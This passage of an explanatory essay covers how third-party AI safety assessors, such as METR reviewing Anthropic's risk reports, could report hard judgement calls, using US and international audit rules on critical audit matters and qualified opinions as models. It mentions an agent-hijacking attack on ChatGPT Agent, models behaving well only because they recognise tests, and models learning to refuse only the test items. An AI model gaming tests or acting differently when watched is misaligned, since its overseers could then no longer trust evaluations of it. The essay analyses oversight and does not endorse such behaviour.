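# Reporting the hardest judgement calls in third-party AI safety assessments without implying an overall verdict

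## What an assessment report says, and how a part is mistaken for the whole

In a third-party AI safety assessment, a person or organisation outside an AI company examines the company or one of its systems. The assessor usually works from material the public cannot see, and makes some judgement calls that another competent assessor might have made differently. METR, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published such a call in May 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through the automation of research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, but agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Readers who take either half of this finding for the whole will conclude that Anthropic failed the assessment or that it passed without reservation.

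Both readers conclude too much, because METR had reviewed only one section of one document, about one kind of danger. Assessors who want to be open about their hardest calls have to decide how much to publish about them and stop readers from reading a published difficulty as a verdict on the whole system or company.

### Who assesses AI developers

Donations pay for most of METR's work. By its own account METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it makes heavy use of free access to their models, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a narrower job. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, in October 2026 it was reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. (A risk report is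 a developer's own published argument about how much risk its models pose.)

Governments have their own institutes for this. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models and products under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this arrangement from the company's side. Commercial firms also take part. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to run model evaluations and adversarial tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), lists law firms, accounting firms and security testers as further candidates.

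In most of these arrangements the developer has considerable power over the assessor. Reuters reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Knowing who the assessor is helps a reader consider these pressures, but it is a poor guide to how deep the work went. In October 2026 METR published a review of a single document. Two weeks later it published an investigation that, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, drew on interviews with employees and on internal data that Anthropic provided over about eleven weeks.

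### Testing a model, reviewing a risk report, auditing a company

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. "Assessment" covers either or both. They use "audit" for a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

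A test of a model or product yields facts about what it did, but even a plain technical test can involve judgement. In July 2025 CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on websites on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. CAISI at first thought attackers could do nothing with them. It changed that judgement after further analysis, when its team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and the combined attack worked about half the time.

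A review of a risk report instead examines the developer's argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this a holistic review and classes it as a form of "confirmation", along with re-running a developer's tests and checking whether those tests measure what they should. Reviewers trace the steps from evidence to conclusion and look for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The main weakness, which the Forum concedes, is that documents describe the design a company intended, and practice may differ. The Forum distinguishes confirmation from "robustness" work, where assessors apply their own methods, and from "supplementation", where they mostly lend the developer expertise or staff. Reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,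 worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

An audit of a company covers much more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine all of a developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance, including who decides on a release and whether staff cut corners. In a December 2025 survey of the field, they wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet exist, though they counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report among the first audits at the lowest level in their scheme. Most assessments at that time concerned what models can do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since examined one kind of risk inside four companies at once.

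### The parts of a report

An assessment report can contain up to six parts that matter here, and a reader can draw something different from each.

The scope statement sets out what the assessor examined and what it left out. Brundage and colleagues want it to give the reason for each exclusion, such as a lack of resources or a company's refusal of access. Readers can learn from a good scope statement where the findings stop, but they learn nothing, good or bad, about what was left out. SecureBio's eventual result on the chapter about chemical and biological weapons, for example, will have no bearing on Anthropic's chapter about misaligned models. METR's reports also include a redaction summary statement, a short notice of whether anything the company had METR remove mattered to METR's conclusions. According to the one in the October review, Anthropic had held a veto over publication and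 had redacted nothing.

The procedures are the tests the assessor ran, the documents they reviewed and the interviews they conducted. An expert can use them to judge whether the work could have caught a given problem, and perhaps to repeat the work. They do not show how the assessor interpreted the results.

Findings are the results themselves. METR found, for example, that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error is definite and easy to understand, but the finding alone doesn't show how much it should reduce confidence in Anthropic's conclusion.

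A critical matter is a part of the assessment that required especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement and that the assessor describes for that reason. The idea comes from company auditing, where the US term is critical audit matter. METR does not use the term, but its May 2026 review contains a judgement of this kind. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key domain of research. An assessor who gave less weight to the lack of such reports could have remained in doubt. Describing something as a critical matter means that the assessor found it hard to judge, which does not by itself imply that anything is wrong.

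The assurance level is how much confidence in the conclusion the assessor's access and work can justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give sample conclusions for each, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | Typical length | A conclusion it could support | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
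| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | The auditor repeated the company's capability tests with the same results, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The company hid no training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company kept to agreed limits on further training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

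Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for the first level to several million dollars a year for the upper two. When they wrote, they considered the fourth level infeasible. The level measures only the auditor's confidence, though a high one is easily mistaken for good news about the company. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

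The last part is the overall verdict, the assessor's single conclusion about everything they examined. Company auditors call it the opinion. It answers the question most readers have, within the limits of the scope, but on its own it does not show how close the decision was. Two assessors may publish the same sentence concluding that a risk is low, even though one reached that conclusion after a week of agreement and the other after a month of argument.

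### Three routes to harm

Suppose a developer's models can cause serious harm in three ways: criminals misuse a model, thieves steal it, or it acts in ways nobody intended. An assessor tests only for misuse and estimates a 1% risk of serious harm from it over the coming year. The total risk, meaning the chance of serious harm in at least one of the three ways, could then be anywhere from 1%, if the other two cannot happen, to 100%, if either is certain to end in serious harm. The misuse test provides no evidence about where in that range the total falls.

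The total risk is at least as large as the largest of the three risks and no larger than their sum, up to a maximum of 100%. If the assessor had tested all three routes and found a 1% risk for each, the total would be between 1%, if the three harms only ever happen together, and 3%, if no two of them ever do. If the routes were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. If the assessor had tested only misuse and theft and found 1% for each, the total could still be as high as 100%, because the third risk would be unknown.

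If the assessor puts misuse at 40%, the total risk is at least 40%, however well the company has handled everything else. An unfavourable result on one part can therefore show that the whole is bad, but a favourable one can't show that the whole is good. If the assessor instead puts misuse at 1%, a reader who is sure that theft carries at most a 5% risk and unintended behaviour at most 10% can cap the total at 16%, but 15 of those 16 percentage points come from the reader's own estimates.

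All this assumes that somebody has listed the routes correctly. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as though it were enough to judge the whole, and they describe four ways in which auditors and their readers make this mistake. Auditors may examine a company's best-known product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. They may test one configuration, after which the company loosens a filter or connects a new tool. They may find each component safe although the assembly is not, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them once it is part of software that chains many steps together. Or they may check the security of the public service while the stored model is vulnerable to theft, so that a thief could run it without any of the safeguards they checked. Brundage and colleagues point out that the favourable finding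 in the first case is not false and misleads only when someone takes it as representative of the company.

### Three ways to misread a critical matter

Readers already react very differently to the same assessment. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) put two judgements into one sentence: catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published a companion report on the speed of Anthropic's progress the same day. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of the companion report's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote of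 the same report that the situation "looks rather grim". The two may care about different things in it. People who see only a headline have less information, although a headline can include both halves of a finding. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz headed an item with the news that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

Readers are prone to more specific mistakes about critical matters. Suppose an assessor reviews a developer's risk report and reaches a favourable overall verdict. The assessor adds that the hardest call was whether the model behaved well in tests only because it recognised them as tests, and describes the extra experiments used to decide.

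A reader can mistake the report of a hard judgement call for a hidden qualification. In company auditing, a qualified opinion is favourable except for a stated problem or gap in the evidence. The reader suspects that the assessor found such a problem but left it out of the verdict to be polite. The developer then looks worse only because one question about its model was hard to judge.

Another reader mistakes the passage for a separate approval of the part it describes, confirming that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. The developer's sales staff might quote it that way. The assessor considered this question only as far as the overall verdict required, and gave no separate verdict on it.

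A third reader is reassured that the assessor "dealt with" the concern. This reader doesn't have to believe that the assessor approved anything to stop worrying. Reading about the extra experiments is enough, even if they left much of the doubt unresolved, and the reader may end up more confident than if the assessor had never raised the subject.

The first mistake makes readers too harsh and the other two make them too lenient, so correcting one can encourage another. For example, if an assessor tries to dispel suspicion of a hidden problem by stressing how thoroughly the team examined the matter, that emphasis can falsely reassure readers.

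### What an assessor can choose to publish

The assessor in this example has four options. The first is to publish only the verdict that the developer's conclusion is sound within the stated scope. Readers get a clear answer but don't learn about the difficulty over tests.

The second is a verdict with critical matters. The assessor leaves the favourable conclusion unchanged and explains alongside it why test recognition was hard to judge and what the team did about it.

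Or the assessor can publish findings without a verdict. The report then lists the experiments and their results, including how often the model appeared to notice it was being tested, and readers decide what these imply about the developer's conclusion.

The remaining option is a graded verdict, which places the conclusion on a scale rather than calling it favourable or unfavourable. The scale may rank what was assessed, from weak safeguards to strong ones, or the assessor's confidence, as the AALs do. A report can use both scales but has to keep them separate, because "moderate" means something different on each.

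Readers of the same assessment may also receive different versions. Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board should get the full report, while the public gets a standard summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. An assessor could then discuss a critical matter at length in the board's report, and the public would see the verdict without that discussion.

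## Critical audit matters in company audits

Since 2019, auditors of the largest companies listed in the United States have had to describe their hardest judgement calls publicly. The rule requiring this also prescribes wording meant to keep readers from treating each description as a separate verdict. AI assessors can draw on several years of practice under this rule and on the continuing debate about whether the disclosures are useful.

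### Why investors wanted more than pass or fail

An auditor checks the financial statements in which a company's management reports its profits, debts and assets, and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly, meaning without errors large enough to matter to an investor. For decades, the published report contained little beyond that opinion and some standard wording. A company whose profits depended on estimates about the next ten years could receive the same favourable opinion as one with its money in the bank.

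The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017), the PCAOB observed that the auditor's report had hardly changed since the 1940s, while companies increasingly relied on estimates. For example, a company has to estimate an asset's fair value, the price it would sell for, when nobody is trading the asset. Auditors often made difficult judgements about such estimates but did not describe those judgements to investors in their reports.

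A US Treasury advisory committee recommended a fuller auditor's report in 2008, and some investors later told the PCAOB that one would have helped them before and during that year's financial crisis. The PCAOB consulted on the idea in 2011, published drafts in 2013 and 2016, and received 491 letters in all. Investors, analysts and the larger accounting firms mostly supported publishing critical audit matters. Companies and members of audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor) mostly opposed it. In the *Statement on Adoption of an Auditing Standard on the Auditor's Report*, a PCAOB board member recalled suggestions to go much further, with a wide-ranging "auditor's discussion and analysis" that would comment on whether a company's accounting was conservative or aggressive.

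In June 2017 the PCAOB adopted a compromise, auditing standard AS 3101, which kept the pass-or-fail opinion and added CAMs alongside it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved the standard that October, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *The Auditor's Report* (2017). The CAM rules took effect for the largest companies' financial years ending on or after 30 June 2019, and for most other companies about eighteen months later. They do not apply to audits of brokers, most investment companies, employee benefit plans or "emerging growth companies", a legal category for certain newer listed companies.

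### The test for a critical audit matter

Suppose a company bought a competitor for $500 million more than the competitor's identifiable assets were worth. The company records the extra $500 million as an asset called goodwill and must regularly check whether the purchase is still worth that much. The answer depends on forecasts of future sales, so the auditor has to judge whether the forecasts are reasonable.

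Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a judgement can be a critical audit matter only if the auditor raised it with the audit committee or was required to. An auditor therefore can't keep a required matter out of the report by failing to tell the committee about it. Auditors must tell the committee about significant risks, unusual transactions and certain accounting estimates, so a large and uncertain goodwill figure would normally meet this condition.

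The matter must also relate to material accounts or disclosures. US courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017) sets out the Board's reasoning, with goodwill as an example. If the goodwill is material, the auditor's work on it can be a CAM even if the company never reduced the goodwill's value. But suppose an auditor struggled over a lawsuit and finally agreed that a loss was so unlikely that the accounts need not mention it. However hard that decision was, it can't be a CAM because it does not relate to anything in the accounts.

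Some investors wanted to drop this condition, because many accounting frauds begin with amounts too small to be material. Companies and accounting firms wanted to tighten it, so that a matter would have to be material in itself. They feared that many passages on lesser matters might look like a piecemeal opinion, in which an auditor approves parts of the accounts after rejecting the accounts as a whole or declining to give an opinion on them. The Board kept its wording, saying the stricter version would give investors fewer matters and less information about the audit.

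Finally, the matter must have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The standard lists six factors for the auditor to consider:

- the risk that the accounts contain a material error;
- how much judgement management had to use, particularly in uncertain estimates;
- any significant unusual transactions;
- how subjective the auditor's own tests or their interpretation were;
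- how much effort the matter took, including help from specialists;
- the nature of the evidence.

Several accounting firms tried out the factors before the PCAOB adopted them, and the one about evidence appeared to be among the most useful. No topic is automatically a critical audit matter. For example, auditors must presume there is a risk that a company records its revenue fraudulently, but revenue is a critical audit matter only if it was especially hard to judge in that audit.

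Critics replied that two auditors could look at the same facts and publish different matters, since an inexperienced auditor finds more things difficult. The Board accepted that this might happen and said the differences would be informative. That would be true if investors could compare several auditors' reports on the same company, but an investor normally has only one and can't tell from it whether the company was hard to audit or the auditor was inexperienced.

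For every matter that meets the conditions about the audit committee and materiality, the standard requires the auditor to record whether it was a CAM and why. The record must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor from outside the team to follow. Inspectors can therefore use it to question omissions that the public would never notice.

### What the auditor has to write

For each CAM, the auditor must:

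1. identify it;
2. describe the main considerations that made it a CAM;
3. describe how the audit addressed it;
4. refer to the relevant accounts or disclosures.

For the third item, the auditor may describe the approach, the procedures, the outcome, any key observations, or some combination of these. An auditor who lists only the procedures has complied. In 2016 a working group of investors told the PCAOB that they would value the auditor's findings most. The Board encouraged auditors to include findings but did not require them to.

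A prescribed introduction to the critical audit matters (CAMs) repeats their definition and states that communicating them "does not alter in any way our opinion on the financial statements". It also states that the auditor is not "providing separate opinions on the critical audit matters" or on the related accounts. The auditor may not add language that seems to limit their responsibility, or use a CAM in place of a qualification.

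These statements tell readers that the passage is neither a hidden qualification nor a separate approval of the goodwill figure. Nothing in the introduction addresses readers who feel reassured merely because the auditor ran extra tests. Some commenters suggested adding that a description of procedures does not indicate the result of any one of them, which might have helped. The Board rejected this and other additions because readers could take them as disclaiming or playing down the CAMs.

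An auditor who finds no CAMs must still include the heading and the definition in the report, followed by the sentence "We determined that there are no critical audit matters." Readers can then distinguish an auditor who looked and found none from one who was not required to look. The PCAOB wrote into the standard that it expects most audits to produce at least one CAM.

### How the international standard differs

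In 2014, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards auditors use in many countries, issued ISA 701, which calls the equivalent disclosures key audit matters (KAMs). The PCAOB Investor Advisory Group's *Most Decision-Useful Critical or Key Audit Matters for 2023* (2024) quotes the definition of KAMs as matters that, in the auditor's professional judgement, were "of most significance in the audit". Like a CAM, a KAM must come from what the auditor told the people who oversee the company. From those matters, the auditor picks out the ones that needed significant attention, then chooses the most significant.

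Under ISA 701 the auditor ranks the matters within one audit, while under AS 3101 the auditor decides whether a matter was especially hard. Even a simple audit has some matter that was more significant than the rest, so the international test may produce a disclosure where the American one would not. The definition of a key audit matter also has no separate condition about material accounts. Several commenters urged the PCAOB to adopt the international test, and one argued that the American wording left auditors too much discretion. The Board kept its own test because investors had asked for the auditor's point of view.

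ISA 701 also lets the auditor decide whether to report what the tests showed, so the two standards are almost identical on outcomes, but it allows national rules to require more. European Union law, adopted in 2014 when the United Kingdom was still a member, requires auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers to give their key observations "where relevant". In 2013, the UK had already introduced a requirement for auditors to describe the risks that most affected the audit's strategy, its use of resources and the team's work.

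### Two published examples, Boeing and Rolls-Royce

Each year, the Investor Advisory Group, which advises the PCAOB on behalf of investors, selects the disclosures it considers most useful. Ho reported in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* that the group's choices from 2024 annual reports included a CAM on Boeing by the accounting firm Deloitte and a KAM on the British engine maker Rolls-Royce by PwC. Both concern contracts that take years to complete.

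Deloitte's title, "Cost Estimates for Fixed-Price Development Contracts", identifies the difficult judgement. A company might agree to develop an aircraft for a fixed price of $100 million and have spent $40 million so far. Under a common accounting method, it counts revenue in proportion to the share of the expected total cost it has spent. If it expects the whole job to cost $80 million, the work is half done, and it reports $50 million of revenue and $10 million of profit to date. If it expects a cost of $100 million, it reports no profit. If it expects $120 million, it must report the whole $20 million loss at once. These results differ only because management's estimate of the total cost differs.

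An auditor might test such an estimate by comparing the company's earlier forecasts with the actual costs, or by asking the engineers what work remains. The anonymous investor who nominated the Boeing passage praised it for showing how the auditor handled the problem, and Ho called it unusually specific for an American report.

The Rolls-Royce passage also states the outcome in one sentence. It covers "management's estimates for long term contract accounting and associated provisions", so PwC is agreeing with the company's figures rather than offering its own. (A provision is money that a company sets aside in its accounts for a likely cost.) PwC calls the estimates "materially appropriate", which allows for errors too small to matter to an investor. The sentence ends "in the context of the financial statements taken as a whole", so that nobody takes it for a separate opinion on the contracts.

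PwC's sentence does not show where in the reasonable range the estimates fell. Suppose the auditor of the imaginary aircraft contract considers any total cost between $78 million and $84 million defensible. Profit to date could then be anything from about $7.6 million to $11.3 million. That difference might be immaterial for a very large company, and the auditor could call the estimate materially appropriate even if management had chosen the most flattering figure in the range.

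The sentence also adds less information than it seems to, because a favourable opinion on the accounts already implies that the auditor found no uncorrected material error in the contract figures. Elizabeth Mooney, the investor who nominated the passage, still valued having the finding in writing. Some investors had asked the PCAOB in 2016 for disclosure of whether management's estimates were balanced, mildly optimistic or mildly pessimistic. That would give readers information the overall opinion leaves out, but it would also look much more like a separate verdict on the estimates. METR went further in this direction in its May 2026 review, which criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed with the company's conclusion.

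### The objections of 2017

Some opponents of the new standard predicted that descriptions of audit procedures would soon become boilerplate, copied from one report to the next. The Board answered that it expected auditors to write about the particular company in language that investors could understand. Because it wanted tailored descriptions, it also omitted the two sample CAMs published with the 2016 draft from the final release.

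The prediction was at least partly right. In a report posted in January 2026, the Investor Advisory Group complained that many auditors use the same topics every year. Repetition can be justified, since a company that builds aircraft will have uncertain contract costs every year. But PCAOB staff also found a more basic fault. Some auditors had not accurately described how they addressed a critical audit matter, according to *Audit Focus*, a 2024 staff note on common failings.

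Critics also objected to the cost and feared that the extra work would delay audits. The Board replied that the effort would depend on the audit's complexity. It limited the duty to the current year's audit, exempted some kinds of company and gave smaller companies longer to prepare. These measures limit the cost, but they don't show that the benefit exceeds it.

Opponents also worried about liability. Each CAM is a new public statement by the auditor, and a shareholder who loses money could cite it in court as evidence that the auditor knew where the risks were. The auditor could reply that the CAM had also warned investors. The requirement that a CAM relate to material accounts also limits how many CAMs an auditor has to report. Neither point removes the risk, and auditors can't protect themselves with disclaimers because they are banned from using language that plays down their responsibility.

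The most fundamental objection was that auditors would reveal things the company had not. Traditionally in the United States, management provides information about the company and the auditor attests to it. Companies feared that auditors would disclose confidential or commercially sensitive facts, or seem to contradict management. The Board pointed out that no rule had ever forbidden auditors to report new information, and that auditors were already required to do so when they seriously doubted a company could stay in business. It also argued that a federal reporting duty should override any duty of confidentiality under state law.

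The Board nevertheless didn't require auditors to publish new information about the company unless they needed it to explain why something was a CAM or how they dealt with it. Investors thought even this limit restrained auditors too much. The Board expected auditors to have to publish such information only rarely, because a company that knows what its auditor is about to write has a reason to disclose the facts first. The same pressure could work on AI developers, although Anthropic was entitled to veto METR's October 2026 review, which a listed company can't simply do to its auditor's report.

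Some commenters predicted that auditors and audit committees would speak less freely if their conversations could become public. The Board replied that auditors would still have to raise the same matters. Later interviews give the Board's view some support. The PCAOB spoke to more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and 90% had discussed CAMs with their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. Most described the discussions as robust. But chairs would rarely tell a regulator if they had become less open with their auditors, and the interviews can't show which subjects never came up.

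### The dispute in 2026

The Investor Advisory Group has been asking for changes to AS 3101 since 2023. It says the word "especially" in the standard discourages auditors from reporting CAMs. The average report contained only about 1.5 of them. Martin Baumann, who was the PCAOB's chief auditor when it adopted the standard, suggested changing "especially" to "more".

The group's January 2026 report goes further, according to Lynn's summary in *PCAOB Investor Advisory Group Reports on CAMs* (2026). It recommends that the PCAOB require auditors to state their conclusions, and that auditors choose topics that are less routine and report more matters. The group's members also want more figures and fuller descriptions of procedures. Jared Goodman, who manages investments for Colorado's public employees' pension fund, told the group that the UK leads the world in audit reports. He said British KAMs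 often contain the conclusions and numbers that American CAMs usually lack.

Two of the three disclosures that the group picked for 2024 came from British companies, Rolls-Royce and the caterer Compass. This is weak evidence about auditing in general, because the group chose from only 20 nominations covering 11 companies, and the nominators were looking for good examples. But it does show that fuller reporting is possible. PwC and KPMG wrote the two British passages and also audit large American companies, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference. Experiments would be needed to find out whether readers draw better conclusions from the fuller version.

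The Center for Audit Quality, whose members are accounting firms, advised the PCAOB against a new standard-setting project on CAMs, citing evidence that CAMs were meeting their objectives, according to its *Audit Insider* newsletter (2026). The objectives in AS 3101 are modest, since CAMs are only meant to inform investors which judgements were hardest and how auditors handled them. CAMs can do this and still omit the findings that the advisory group wants. Corporate finance executives are less satisfied with the current disclosures and asked the PCAOB to examine whether CAMs are useful to readers at all, according to FEI Daily's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment*.

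These letters answered a consultation that the PCAOB opened in June 2026. Thomson Reuters, in *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time*, reported that one proposed project would examine why the average number of CAMs keeps falling. The decline is hard to interpret without such work, because auditors may be avoiding awkward disclosures, or they may have become so used to certain estimates that they no longer find them especially challenging. The project would also look at difficult areas of an audit that fall outside the definition of a CAM, such as the lawsuit in the earlier example.

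Critical audit matters (CAMs) had been on the PCAOB's research agenda since November 2023, but the November 2026 version of its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists them under neither research nor standard-setting. PCAOB staff note that people disagree about how useful the disclosures are, and plan another review of how the rule has worked before deciding whether to pursue research, new rules or guidance.

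## Qualified opinions, disclaimers and reports without a conclusion

A critical audit matter doesn't change the auditor's opinion, but an auditor who finds a serious error, or can't get the evidence to rule one out, must change it. Auditing standards determine how far a problem in one part of the accounts affects the opinion on the whole. They also restrict what an auditor may say about individual parts after failing the accounts or refusing to judge them.

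### Choosing the opinion

The auditor must decide whether the problem is a material error or missing evidence, and whether its actual or possible effects are confined to part of the accounts or pervasive. The table combines these answers as in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which also wrote the rules on key audit matters. The examples come from that standard and its American counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017).

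| | Confined effects | Pervasive effects |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | **Qualified opinion.** The company values its unsold goods at what they cost, although they are now worth less | **Adverse opinion.** The company leaves a newly bought subsidiary out of the group's accounts |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | **Qualified opinion.** The auditor has no audited figures for one foreign affiliate | **Disclaimer of opinion.** Nobody counted the unsold goods for two years, and the records of what older property cost are gone |

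Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items, if they are confined to items that make up a substantial part of the accounts, or if they concern a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding the accounts. A gap in the evidence about one item can therefore be enough for a disclaimer. The standard sets no percentage at which an effect becomes pervasive, so choosing the opinion can itself be a difficult judgement.

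Both standards also control the wording. A qualified opinion must use a phrase such as "except for", because "subject to" is not clear or forceful enough. If evidence is missing, the exception must refer to the possible effects on the accounts. The PCAOB rejects "except for the limitation on our audit", which describes a gap in the auditor's work but not what might be wrong with the company's figures. An auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong may not disclaim an opinion to avoid saying so.

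### An AI developer refuses access to its training data

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on a new model and hires an assessor to give an overall verdict on whether the report is accurate. The assessor asks to search the training data, but the developer refuses, citing trade secrets.

The training data could disprove the report's claim that the developer removed leaked medical records before training. It could also undermine the claim that the model refuses almost every harmful request in a standard set of tests. If those requests were in the training data, the model might have learned to refuse them in particular and still comply with others.

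If the assessor has tested refusals independently with new requests, only the claim about medical records remains unchecked. If that claim is important but doesn't affect the rest of the report, the assessor would give a qualified verdict that the report is accurate except for the possible effects of what a search for medical records might have found. But if the report's main conclusions depend on the standard tests and the assessor has no other evidence about refusals, the possible effects are pervasive and the assessor should issue a disclaimer.

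The developer might instead relent and let the assessor see the data. If the assessor found medical records but nothing else wrong, the verdict would still be qualified, now because of a known error. If the assessor found the test requests with approved answers, and new tests showed that the model often complied with other harmful requests, the verdict would be adverse.

Before an auditor disclaims because of a restriction imposed by management, the IAASB requires the auditor to ask management to lift it, then raise the matter with the people who oversee the company and look for other evidence. In the AI case, the assessor could write several hundred new requests and compare the refusal rates. Failing to carry out one procedure doesn't limit an audit if another provides enough evidence. If these steps fail and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where that is practicable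 and legal, and otherwise disclaim. The PCAOB says auditors should ordinarily disclaim when restrictions imposed by the client significantly limit the audit. Neither rule exempts a developer with an honest concern about trade secrets, since the evidence is missing whatever the motive.

Evidence that a developer refuses to provide differs from evidence that does not yet exist. Nobody can have conclusive evidence about how a pending lawsuit will end, and the PCAOB allows a clean opinion if the available evidence supports management's treatment of it. An assessor also can't know how people will use a model next year, but could still endorse a developer's forecast if the evidence for it was good enough. That forecast might be a suitable critical matter. The training data already exists, so the developer's refusal to share it is a limit on the assessment.

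The developer could avoid a disclaimer by hiring the assessor to check only the test results. Similarly, an auditor may give an opinion on a balance sheet alone, and the PCAOB does not count this as a limitation if the auditor has full access to the information behind it. But readers know that a full set of accounts also includes statements of income and cash flows. If a company presents what should be a full set and omits the cash flow statement, the auditor will normally qualify the opinion. AI developers have no equally settled list of what a full assessment covers. Readers may therefore not notice what a narrow one omits, so the scope statement has to list the omissions.

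### Why a critical matter can't replace a qualification

If an unresolved problem calls for a qualified opinion, an auditor can't give a clean opinion and describe the problem as a critical matter instead, even though a careful reader would still find it there. To give a clean opinion, the auditor must have completed an audit that meets the PCAOB's standards and concluded that the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. The auditor can't reach that conclusion if a material error remains or important evidence is missing.

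The layout of the report helps readers distinguish the qualification from the key audit matters. In the IAASB's model of a qualified report, a section headed "Basis for Qualified Opinion" describes the misvalued goods and states how much the error changes profit and other figures. A later section covers key audit matters and introduces them as additional to that problem. The separation is less clear under the American standard, because the auditor has to consider whether the matter behind the qualification is also a critical audit matter.

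In the AI example, an assessor who found medical records in the training data could not give a clean verdict and add that the developer's filter had been hard to evaluate. Once the assessor has found the records, the filter is no longer hard to evaluate, and the verdict should include the error if it is material.

### The ban on piecemeal opinions

Suppose the assessor disclaims an overall conclusion but adds that, in their opinion, the developer protects the model well against theft. The developer could quote that sentence in a press release, and many readers would take it for the result of the whole assessment.

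After auditors give an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, the PCAOB forbids them from giving piecemeal opinions on individual items in the accounts, because these "tend to overshadow or contradict" the adverse opinion or disclaimer. The IAASB similarly bans clean opinions on parts of the accounts because they would be contradictory.

The better reason for the ban is that a favourable opinion on one part may overshadow the verdict on the whole. Judging one part is logically compatible with being unable to judge the whole. The ban therefore withholds some true and possibly useful information so that readers don't give it too much weight.

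Both standards require an auditor who disclaims an opinion to report any other serious faults they know about. In the AI example, the assessor would have to leave out the favourable opinion on theft but report any known security failure serious enough to affect the verdict. This is the same asymmetry as in the example of the three routes to harm, though a developer might call it unfair.

Under the ban, an auditor who has no basis for an opinion on the year's profits and cash flows may still give a clean opinion on the company's position at the end of the year, because the disclaimer does not cover the accounts as a whole. A company can also commission a separate report on a single item. Similarly, an AI assessor could accept a separate job on protection against theft, with enough access and work to support a verdict on that subject alone.

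The IAASB applies similar reasoning to key audit matters. A report that disclaims an opinion must not include a section on key audit matters unless a law requires one. The auditor still explains why evidence was missing, but describing work on other difficult matters could make the accounts seem more credible in those areas than they should. The IAASB therefore has auditors leave the section out instead of adding a warning to it.

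AS 3105 does not require auditors to report critical audit matters when they disclaim an opinion or give an adverse one. The IAASB still allows key audit matters alongside an adverse opinion, perhaps because an auditor who gives one has gathered enough evidence to judge the accounts. The PCAOB also tells auditors who disclaim an opinion because of a limited scope not to list the procedures they performed, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer.

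If an AI assessor copied all these rules and was refused access, the report would only explain the disclaimer and describe any serious faults. It would leave out experiments that had gone well, which would be a considerable loss if other researchers could have learned from those experiments.

### Procedures and findings without a conclusion

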